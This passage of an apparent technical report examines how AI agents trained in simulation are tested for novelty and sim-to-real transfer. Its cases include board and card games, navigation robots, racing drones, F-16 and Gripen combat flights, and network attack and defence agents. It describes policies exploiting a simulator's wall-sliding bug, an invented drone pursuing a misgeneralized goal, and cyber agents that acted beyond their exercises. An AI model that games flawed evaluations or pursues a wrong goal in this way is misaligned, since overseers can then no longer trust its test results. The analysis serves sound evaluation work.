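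Gimitest can also pass the simulator's source code to a language model, GPT-4 in the published example. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the model picks out quantities such as gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, then writes tests that vary them. Gimitest runs the tests and logs the results. This saves a lot of work, but the model won't find a wind setting in the code if the simulator has no wind. People still have to supply the missing items on the difference list and decide what counts as a failure.

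### Changes nobody announces

A novelty is a change in rules, objects, dynamics or opponents that was absent from training. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme funded research on how AI systems cope with novelty. It treated detecting a change, characterizing it and adapting to it as separate abilities.

Testing for them requires a trial in which neither the agent nor its developer knows what will change or when. The agent first plays a series of normal games to establish a baseline. At some point, the tester changes the game without warning, and the agent plays on. Other trials contain no change at all, because an agent that constantly reports changes would otherwise get a perfect score for detection. The main measures are:

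- **Detection:** the share of changed trials in which the agent reports a change, how many games it takes to do so, and the share of unchanged trials with a false alarm.
- **Loss:** B − E, where B is the average score before the change and E is the average over the first few games after it.
- **Recovery:** (L − E)/(B − E), where L is the average over the last few games.

If an agent wins 80% of its games before the change, 50% just after it and 68% by the end, it has lost 30 points and recovered 18 of them, or 60%. But the old score may no longer be possible. If an agent trained on the changed game wins only 70%, then 70% is the fairer target, and the recovery is (68 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 90%.

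Most game-trained agents stop learning once deployed and have no way to report a change in the rules or their surroundings. They can't adapt to regain their old score, so the trial measures only how far the score falls and whether a separate monitor or a human operator notices.

### Fixed strategies under changed rules

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, a study funded by SAIL-ON, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) measured how novelty affects strategies that can't adapt. They point out that updating a system in service may be impossible or too slow. They tested hand-written rules, not game-trained agents, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about learned policies.

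The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator nothing. Kejriwal and colleagues had 30 strategies play each other for 100 rounds per pairing, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets. The second game was two-player Texas hold'em, with ten strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pairing.

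Each pair of players divides a total score of 1 between them. The impact of a change is the average absolute difference that it makes to these scores:

impact = average over all pairings of |score after − score before|

Under the altered payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the average scores of 28 of the 30 strategies differed significantly from their baselines. The scores for always cooperating and always defecting varied most, from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Scores for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, varied much less. As expected, multiplying every payoff by 100 did not change the scores.

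The poker changes mostly had less effect. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had an impact of about 0.09, and limiting players to folding or betting everything after the first shared cards had one of about 0.07. Reordering the hand rankings, so that a high card might beat a full house, had a smaller effect. Kejriwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategies are more resilient to such changes.

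That conclusion is doubtful, because the scores are relative. If a change makes both players equally bad, they still divide the total as before and the impact is zero. This may well happen when all the strategies keep playing by the old ranking of hands. A player who knew the new ranking might beat them all, so a tester should add such a player to the pool.

A lower score can also be mistaken for a loss of skill. One altered set of payoffs gave both players the same number of points in every round, whatever they did. All the strategies then scored 0.5, so the best ones appeared to have lost their advantage, but only because skill no longer affected the score. Regret would be zero in this case because no other strategy could have done better.

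Kejriwal and colleagues measure a strategy's robustness by its average score after the changes. By this measure, a poker player that acted at random was the most robust. They suggest that a rule change can't do much damage to a strategy with no pattern. But the random player was already beating the two most elaborate strategies before any rules changed, leaving one of them with only 24% of the money. A high score after a change can mean that the player was already strong against these opponents, so results tables should list the change in score in a separate column.

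### Telling three failures apart

After a change, an agent may score lower because it has lost its skill, is pursuing the wrong goal, or hasn't detected the change. The following example and its figures are invented.

A game-trained drone guards a radio mast, which always stood at the north end of the site in training. When an intruder appears, the drone should fly to the mast, drive the intruder away and land safely. If its flight data look abnormal, it should switch to a cautious setting with shorter flights. The tester runs 100 flights in each condition, then another 100 in which the operator selects the cautious setting.

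| Condition | Mast guarded and safe landing | Safe landing | Reached the north end | Mast guarded and safe landing, cautious setting chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92 | 97 | 95 | 90 |
| Strong gusts | 41 | 48 | 50 | 44 |
| Mast moved to the east end | 4 | 97 | 94 | 4 |
| Cold halves the battery life | 11 | 12 | 95 | 89 |

In gusts, the drone often crashes in either setting, so it has lost some of its skill. With the mast at the east end, it flies and lands as well as before but goes to the north end, which is goal misgeneralization. In the cold, it reaches the mast but runs out of power on the way home. Choosing the cautious setting by hand nearly restores its normal score, so the drone has the skill and the right goal but fails to detect the change.

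The three poor scores in the first column need different fixes, but a tester who saw only that column might choose more training for all of them. Practice in gusts might well fix the first problem. More practice with the mast at the north end would only strengthen the wrong goal. The drone can already fly in the cold, but it needs a better check on its battery.

### How new a tester's novelty really is

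Passing these tests may show only that an agent can handle the kinds of change testers think of, because testers invent novelties by adjusting the settings they already have. Kejriwal and colleagues concede that their changes were discrete and well defined, whereas real changes may be gradual or come several at a time. Twenty sets of payoffs for one game also amount to little more than one kind of novelty.

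CoinRun is a more worrying case, because an agent could complete thousands of new levels and still ignore a coin that had been moved. Cobbe and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which program generated their training levels.

Testers can reduce the problem by having people who didn't build the simulator write the changes, drawing on accident reports and user complaints. They can also sort the changes into families, such as weather, sensor faults and new rules of engagement, let the developer train on all but one family, and test on the one left out. They should report results separately for each family, because an average over fifty kinds of wind and one new rule mostly measures how well the agent handles wind.

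The changes also have to stay secret. Once a developer adds levels with moved coins to the training set, moving the coin becomes an ordinary held-out variation, and a good score no longer shows that the agent can cope with surprises. A programme that retrains its agent after every failure will therefore need a steady supply of new changes.

The objection applies much less when an agent fails a test. The own goals TiZero scored and the ignored coin are real faults, even if the search that found them was narrow. A pass supports a weaker conclusion, and we can't use it to estimate how often the agent will fail in use unless the tested changes are a fair sample of those it will meet there.

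## Moving from the simulator to physical trials

Almost all the tests described so far ran in software. If an agent will control an aircraft or a robot, part of its evaluation gap comes from differences between the simulator and the physical system. Engineers call this part the sim-to-real gap, and testers can measure it only by running the agent on real equipment. Physical trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most of the evidence will still come from simulation. The first physical trials therefore need to test the simulator as well as the agent.

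### Checking a simulator with paired runs

A simulator used for testing doesn't need to look realistic, but policies that do well in it should also do well in reality. A tester can check this with paired runs:

1. Collect several policies of different quality. With only one, the tester can't find out whether the simulator separates good policies from bad ones.
2. Copy the physical test area into the simulator and choose a set of starting positions.
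3. Run every policy from every start in both worlds, several times each, because physical runs vary.
4. Compare the paths. First, replay the commands from a physical run in the simulator. If the two paths separate although the commands are identical, the simulated physics is probably wrong. Then compare runs in which the policy chose its own commands in each world. A policy can correct small errors as it goes, but a small error can also lead it into a situation it handles badly.
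5. Compare the scores, and count how often the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested a small wheeled robot in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. They put cardboard obstacles in a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into a simulator. Nine policies, trained only on simulated buildings, drove the robot to a series of goals. Each policy made three attempts at each of five trips in each of three layouts, for a total of 405 runs in the room and 405 in the simulator. The physical runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

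A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Each trip also got a route score, which is 0 for a failure and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. To see whether simulated scores predicted real ones, Kadian and colleagues calculated their correlation:

c = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here sᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, pᵢ is its score on the physical robot, and s̄ and p̄ are the averages over all nine policies. A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. A correlation near 0 means that policies with higher simulated scores don't tend to have higher real scores.

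The first tests used settings close to those of a public competition that had used the simulator in 2019. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 for the route score and only 0.18 for success. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while success rates on the real robot varied widely. Simulated route scores put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, so the competition might have had a different winner on real robots.

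### Policies that slid along walls

The main cause was the way the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines do this by default because it makes movement smoother for human players. The policies learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. The route score exaggerated the benefit of these shortcuts because it measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it whenever it touched something, so the shortcuts failed.

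Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulator and ran the same nine policies again. These are the average route scores for five of them:

| Policy's camera and training | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding, noisy movement | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth camera, trained with sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
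| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera, trained without sliding, noisy movement | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With sliding on, the policy that estimated depth from colour images seemed better in the simulator than the one in the second row (0.80 against 0.70), but it did worse on the real robot. With sliding off, the simulator ranked the two correctly. Across all nine policies, turning sliding off raised the correlation between simulated and real results from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score and from 0.18 to 0.844 for success. The number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

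Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings for sliding and random noise in the robot's movements. Neither the best combination nor the original settings included noise, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. Adding noise made the simulator worse at predicting real performance, even though the noise was based on measurements of real robots. The researchers suspect that the noise model didn't match the conditions in their lab.

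The 0.844 is probably somewhat high, because they chose the settings using the same policies and room. Five of the 36 pairs, about one in seven, were also still wrong. But the fault they found was real, and later researchers also switched sliding off, including in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020). A tester with a different robot or simulator has to repeat the check. The quality of the scan matters too, since removing 5% of its surface triangles cut the correlation by 23%.

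A simulator's scores can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If a simulator overstated every policy's win rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect. A tester could use that simulator to pick the best policy, but not to determine whether it wins 60% of its fights.

If an agent faces an opponent, the opponent also has to behave the same way in the simulator and in the physical trials. This is easy to arrange if a program controls the opponent, but human opponents fly differently each time and learn from one run to the next.

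### Training on randomized physics

Developers try to narrow the sim-to-real gap before any physical trial. One method, domain randomization, changes the simulator's physics in every training round. A quantity with a nominal value v, such as drag or the top speed of a motor, takes the value

v × (1 + u),

where u is a random number between −w and w, and the developer chooses the width w. If w is 0.5, the drag might be half its nominal value in one round and 1.4 times that value in the next. The policy doesn't receive these values, so training favours a way of flying that works across the whole range. If the real aircraft lies within the range, the policy has a good chance of coping with it.

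Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained a racing drone this way (*MonoRace*, 2026). They varied 30 physical quantities, mostly by 40% or 50%. During the drone's fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model, mostly by up to 30% and sometimes by more, but the drone kept flying.

The team also flew each policy 100 times in simulation. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but crash rates were much harder to predict. Every policy finished about 90% of its simulated runs. Some of the real crashes were caused by errors in the drone's visual estimate of its position, which the simulator didn't model accurately. A simulator can predict speed well but safety badly, so testers have to check its accuracy on every measure they make a claim about.

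Randomization also can't prepare a policy for a fault that nobody put in the simulator. In hard turns, the Delft drone's accelerometer reached its 16g limit and gave very wrong readings, which led to several crashes. The long camera cables also bent under the load and touched other electronics. Over ten flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images, and two flights ended in crashes.

The team had the software predict the drone's acceleration from a model of its flight whenever the accelerometer readings looked wrong. One policy crashed in two of four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it. The explanation for the crashes is convincing, but three flights are too few to show that the fix is reliable.

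### Correcting the simulator with real flights

Kaufmann and colleagues took a different approach with the racing drone Swift. They didn't randomize its physics in training. Instead, they measured the simulator's errors and corrected them:

1. They trained a first policy in the uncorrected simulator, which took 50 minutes.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while an external motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position.
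3. They compared the true position with the drone's own estimate, and the true acceleration with the simulator's prediction.
4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator. The position errors varied unpredictably, so the simulator drew new ones at random from a statistical model. The acceleration errors were largely repeatable, so it looked up the five most similar moments in the flight data.
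5. They continued training in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as before.

A second round of corrections made almost no difference, changing the lap time by about 0.02 seconds.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that this worked much better than randomization in simulated tests. When they made the aerodynamics more realistic or the position estimates noisy, a policy trained with randomization couldn't finish a single lap, while Swift finished every time. They concede that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other policies the same model of position errors, those policies got further round the track but still didn't finish reliably.

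The Delft drone's later success shows that randomization can work at racing speeds, so the poor result may have had more to do with that particular version than with randomization itself. Both methods have drawbacks. Swift's corrections came from one track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes the track's appearance. Randomization covers more conditions but may make a policy slower. Bahnam and colleagues trained their fastest policy with narrower ranges for several quantities than their most reliable one. They also gave the two policies different rewards, so it's unclear how much the wider ranges reduced speed.

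### What Swift's races tested

Swift won five of its nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If it had lost one more of its races against Vanover or Bitmatta, it would have had a losing record against that pilot. It also recorded the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time.

In its ten losses, Swift hit the opponent's drone four times, hit a gate four times, and was slower twice. Its training game did not include an opponent, so more flight data about drag would not have prevented the four collisions with the opponent's drone.

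Many conditions stayed fixed across the races, which all took place on one indoor track with seven gates. The data for correcting the simulator came from the same track. The human pilots had a week to practise there, on drones with the same weight, shape and power as Swift's. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and could measure its own acceleration. However, its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

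These races were fair in many ways, and they show that a policy can keep most of its skill when it moves from a simulator to a real drone. But they leave open how well Swift would do on a new track without a motion-capture system to correct its simulator first.

### The Abu Dhabi races

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed several of those advantages. The organizers built the drones and equipped each with a single forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors. They banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the restriction on sensors as a deliberate test of how well drones can fly by sight.

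The Delft drone won the main time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout. But each round was a single race, and the results list no finishing time for any of its three human opponents, or for either side in the final. Two other AI drones lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals without a recorded time. The knockout is therefore better evidence of which drones stayed in the air than of which were faster.

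The organizers also held a race for four AI drones at once. The Delft drone couldn't detect the others, and it crashed into one while trying to lap it.

At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim won the final against a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) reports that TII's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds. The best-of-nine final was tied 4–4 before the last race, in which the drone clipped a gate and couldn't continue.

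Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, which TII republished, says that Kim often let the drone lead early and flew clean, controlled lines until it made a mistake. A human needs a longer contest than a single knockout race to find such a tactic. TII's Aaesha Al Shehhi said that her team's drone couldn't recover from a crash as Kim's could, and that unfamiliar lighting or disturbance from a nearby drone could make it lose control. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported the crash and lighting weaknesses in Swift more than two years earlier.

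DroneDJ credits the winner of the main multi-drone race with strong planning and collision avoidance. Khaleej Times describes a four-drone race in which two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spun off course and only one finished. *On Your Own* (2025), by TII researchers, lists mixed human-robot races and better transfer from simulators among the open problems.

### Building up to a live dogfight

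A racing team can replace a broken drone, but an F-16 has people on board, so before a flight, testers connect the aircraft's own computer to a simulator that supplies sensor signals and receives the agent's commands. This hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal late messages, mismatched units and the kind of rounding error that changed the results of Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent. It misses any fault that neither the simulator nor the connected equipment produces. For example, if the simulated accelerometer has no upper limit, the test won't reproduce the Delft drone's crashes.

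According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's air combat agents had to pass simulated tests and then hardware tests before they could fly. The agents were expected to score a kill in more than 90% of fights they started in an attacking position, and to be killed in fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. These pass marks come only from the manufacturer, which doesn't give the agents' actual scores or identify their opponents.

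Flight testers divide the flying into test points, each a planned trial with fixed starting conditions and a stated measure of success. They start with the points where a mistake would do the least harm. In a dogfight, defending is less risky than attacking, because a defending agent tries to get away from the aircraft behind it, and the pilot of that aircraft can see the agent and break off. An attacking agent flies towards the other aircraft, and in a nose-to-nose start both aircraft fly towards each other.

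If the results of a test point differ from the simulator's prediction, the tester should find out why before moving on. After a change to the agent, the tester should repeat some of the easier points, since the new version may have lost an ability the old one had.

### The X-62A flights

In December 2022, agents from four teams controlled the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the programme saved a year or more by skipping its planned trials on smaller aircraft. The flights replaced the simulated F-16 of the AlphaDogfight Trials with a real one. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

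The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't say what they were. A difference in turning performance might have changed the outcome of a fight, but a slightly rougher ride might not have. Four teams had flown different agents, so the programme could check whether the simulator ranked them correctly, but DARPA published no such comparison.

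The next step was to add a human opponent in a real aircraft. By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 test flights and flown dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose fights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the safety pilot would have had little more than a second to react.

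In the physical trials, the human opponent felt g-forces and risked a real collision, unlike in the virtual-reality match of 2020. The fights still took place in test airspace over Edwards Air Force Base, with simulated weapons. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that tests before 2026 relied heavily on simulated sensor data, so the observations were much cleaner than they would be in combat.

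Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of dogfights. The Defense Department also didn't say who won when DefenseScoop asked (*Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He gave no figures, and it isn't clear whether he meant the live flights or simulations.

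The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Shield AI says its engineers altered the agents between flights. This is a sensible way to develop them, but it means the flights didn't all test the same agent, so a win rate for the whole series would have combined results from several versions.

One of those changes shows why the flights were necessary. Pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, much as the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials had. They suggested a rule that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers added it to training. Shield AI claims that this immediately improved precision and safety but gives no measurements.

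It also says that the crews had to stop a fight if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, twice the usual 500-foot minimum in air-to-air practice. A user who wants the agent to fight at 500 feet would need further trials between those two distances.

### Evading simulated missiles

In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents that dodge missiles. The magazine Aerospace America interviewed several participants. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomized conditions, and the best moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five then flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights.

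The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then responded to a simulated missile until the aircraft escaped, was hit or broke a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". The Air Force participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the method worked, but they too had helped to run the project.

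Neither an evasion rate nor a comparison with simulation has been published. The comparison matters more, because the participants said that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and that they were testing whether the agents' skills carried over from the simulator. The simulated missile should have made this comparison fairly easy, since it could follow the same rules in the simulator and in the physical trials. With at least five agents and over 100 test points, the team may well have enough data to calculate a correlation like the one for the wheeled robot.

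Most of the manoeuvres were what pilots expected. To turn left, however, the agent once banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, called the flight "extremely nauseating". The manoeuvre would be a serious fault in an aircraft whose pilot has to keep fighting, but it might be acceptable in a drone. Testers therefore need to know the agent's intended use before they can score the manoeuvre.

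### Using a real sensor

In April 2026, in a project called Have Heat, an agent directing the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's Air Force account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agent used live infrared data to direct the aircraft but doesn't give the number of intercepts.

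Perfect knowledge of the opponent ranked first among the differences between the Trials and live practice, so removing it was important. But an intercept only brings the aircraft into position, and the agent didn't have to win a fight afterwards. The public accounts also don't say whether the T-38 tried to escape. If it flew a predictable route, it was much easier for the sensor to track than an enemy turning hard would be.

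Lockheed Martin calls the 27 intercepts successful without saying how many the agent attempted or how close it had to get. The agent could have succeeded every time, or it could have made 60 attempts and failed more than half of them, which would be a poor result. A parallel project, Have Holidays, tested safety rules designed to stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the operator, but the Air Force published no results for them.

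### Ordinary fighters

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind research aircraft, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with extra equipment under the VENOM programme. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the aircraft's core software is unchanged. The announcement describes no opponents or combat results. DARPA describes the flights as preparation for trials with several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, and acknowledges that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war.

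Sweden had already flown an agent at those longer ranges in a production fighter. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E on three flights. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur flew the aircraft against a crewed Gripen D and signaled the pilot on board when to fire simulated weapons. The aircraft's real sensors supplied the targeting data. Airframer adds that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot on standby.

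The crews varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off the data that a supporting radar aircraft normally supplied. Losing this data is a realistic difference to test, but we don't know what effect it had because the companies did not publish the outcomes of these runs or how often Centaur won.

Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, said it was "not a given" that a pilot could beat an opponent with AI support, but this is a manufacturer's opinion. A Helsing executive said the agent had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. That experience was in simulation, so it can't show how well the agent flies a real aircraft.

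In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, also in fights beyond visual range. The report relies on Saab's account and says that the flights "validated" the agents' combat ability. Readers cannot check this claim because the report does not give the number of flights, describe the opponent or include any results.

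### What the flights leave on the difference list

The flights have removed several differences between the AlphaDogfight Trials and live practice, though never all at once:

| Difference in the Trials | Closest flights | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft | All flights since December 2022 | How far the real aircraft departed from the simulator |
| Exact data on the opponent | Have Heat and the Gripen E flights | Any close dogfight using real sensors |
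| A damaging cone instead of a gun | Shield AI scored the accuracy of simulated gun attacks | Those scores, and any trial with real weapons |
| No minimum separation | X-62A dogfights with a 1,000-foot limit | The number of breaches |
| A pilot who feels no g-forces | X-62A dogfights in 2023 | Who won |
| No unexpected third aircraft | None | Whether an agent would notice one and break off |
| Only five fights for the pilot to learn from | None | Results against pilots who have practised against the same frozen agent for weeks |

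The last two rows would be fairly easy to start on. A frozen agent can fight the same pilots repeatedly in a good flight simulator, and in the first live trials a third aircraft could stay several miles away.

Combining real sensors with a close dogfight will be harder. A hard turn can take the opponent out of the sensor's view just when the agent most needs to know where the opponent is. The Gripen E flights combined real sensors with a crewed opponent, but at long range. Even good results from the X-62A's dogfights and from Have Heat would leave real sensors untested in a close dogfight.

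## Testing cyber agents trained on simulated networks and hacking exercises

A computer network is much easier to copy realistically than an air battle. Testers can run real operating systems on virtual machines, which are computers that run as software, and reset them to the same state after each trial. Even so, most research on agents trained to defend networks tests them only in simulators.

Most cyber agents are one of two types. Defensive agents train by reinforcement learning in simplified network games, and then have to handle real alerts, users and delays. Language-model agents are trained or tested on hacking exercises, and in 2026 several acted on real systems outside the exercise.

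### What a network game leaves out

Researchers have used the CybORG simulator for four public competitions, the CAGE challenges. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) calls CybORG the standard benchmark for autonomous cyber agents. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) explains that the simulated network is in one of a fixed set of states, and an action changes the state only if certain conditions hold. For example, an attacker might have to find a machine before trying to take it over. In the latest challenge, the defenders can gather information, restrict services and deploy decoys.

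According to *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026), defenders in that challenge see only two alerts on each machine, one for a malicious process and one for a connection from an attacker. A real defender has to infer the same facts from logs that also record everyone's ordinary work. These games also advance in turns, so the attacker never gets ahead while the defender is deciding. The attackers usually follow scripts, but Nyberg's team built a simulator in which both sides can learn. The defenders they trained did significantly worse against a trained attacker.

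The simulated networks are small. Early experiments with CybORG, for example, used a single subnet (one section of a network) with few machines. Agents also have a limited choice of actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that CybORG's defenders lack some of the actions available to human operators.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) attributes the resulting sim-to-real gap partly to differences between the simulated and real machines, users and attackers, and partly to how the designer defined the task. An agent trained on a perfect copy of a company's network would still defend it badly if the scoring didn't penalize shutting down the mail server. An agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

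### From one simulator to another

A tester can make the tests more realistic in stages, starting with new network layouts and attackers in the training simulator. An unfamiliar layout alone can sharply reduce an agent's win rate. The tester can then run the frozen policy in a simulator written by someone else, on a small emulated network of virtual machines, on a large emulated network with simulated users, and finally on a live network.

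Simulators usually describe networks differently and offer different actions, so a policy trained in one needs a translator to work in another. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) wrote a translator based on the common stages of an attack, such as finding a machine, taking control of it and removing data. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, they trained attacking agents in one simulator, CyberWheel, and moved them to a second, NetSecGame, without retraining.

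| Version of the attacker | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not given | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The last version adds a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike. With this network, the agent does worse in its training game and no better in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues emphasize that the gap between the two win rates falls from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, but as in some of the Procgen games, the gap is small only because of the lower win rate in the training game.

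The alignment helped much more in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. The aligned attacker won all 20 trials there, while the attacker with translation alone won none. The team also found that transferred policies made similar choices to native ones on emulated machines, but left full emulation results to later work. The policies' win rates could still differ, because one wrong step can end an attack.

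Two earlier projects moved agents from a simulator to emulated machines. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator generated automatically from an emulated network. Agents learned in minutes instead of days and, in preliminary tests, performed just as well on the emulated network. This is the most favourable case, because the agents were tested on the same network that the simulator copied.

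In *NASimEmu* (2023), an attack agent trained in simulation moved through an emulated network of ten machines. The experiment was qualitative, so there is no success rate. Some actions failed because of unreliable connections, and the agent recovered by repeating them. Repetition works when a fault is temporary, but an agent that repeats an action whenever nothing has changed could get stuck on one that can never succeed.

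### Defending 37 machines

The most informative test of trained defensive agents used a cyber range, an emulated network built for security exercises. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and ran them on a range with 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. All the earlier tests they found of such agents on emulated networks used fewer than ten machines.

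Each trial lasted two hours. An automated tool attacked the network while, in some trials, simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The cost at each step was

cost = Σ (confidentiality + integrity) over compromised machines + Σ availability over machines shut down,

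where each value is a rating from 1 to 5, and cutting a machine off costs half its availability. An employee's computer has a confidentiality of 2 and an integrity and availability of 5, so a compromise costs 7 per step and a shutdown costs 5. If the attack could spread no further, shutting the computer down in advance would pay only if the chance of a compromise was above 5/7, or 71%.

Nyberg's team ran 134 trials with four automated defenders. One followed a simple rule of responding to every alert, and one did nothing. The other two were trained agents, one trained with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. Five people experienced in reading security logs also took part. The table gives the average penalty per trial, so lower is better. The direct attacker headed for the payroll server, while the wide-ranging one chose targets more randomly.

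| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker, no users | Wide-ranging attacker, users | Direct attacker, no users | Direct attacker, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 | 10,875 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 11,586 | 12,157 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 12,422 | 14,270 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Trained with noisy alerts | 7,779 | 8,597 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| Humans | Not tested | 2,875 | Not tested | 2,956 |

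Only the agent trained with noisy alerts was more efficient overall than the simple rule, although Nyberg and colleagues conclude that both trained agents were. The other agent had a higher cost than the rule in all four conditions. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing had a lower cost than any automated defender, whether or not users were present.

False alerts were the main problem. Adding users roughly doubled the false-alert rate and raised the noise-trained agent's losses against the direct attacker by about 80%. That agent limited the damage from the attack to 1,655, compared with 2,141 for the humans, but its own shutdowns and blocks caused losses of 4,157, compared with 815 for the humans. Five people are too few to say how large the human advantage is.

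The experiment shows that training with imperfect alerts helps, even though the 1% error rates in training were lower than the false-alert rate on the range, which was 3.3% per step for each type of attack sign when users were present. It doesn't measure how much performance the agents lost in moving from the simulator, because the team reports costs only for the range.

### Faults in the range itself

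Nyberg's team also published a list of what went wrong. The attacking tool malfunctioned for several rounds, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when the agent that does nothing did very well. After that, they started each day with an undefended attack to check that the tool still worked.

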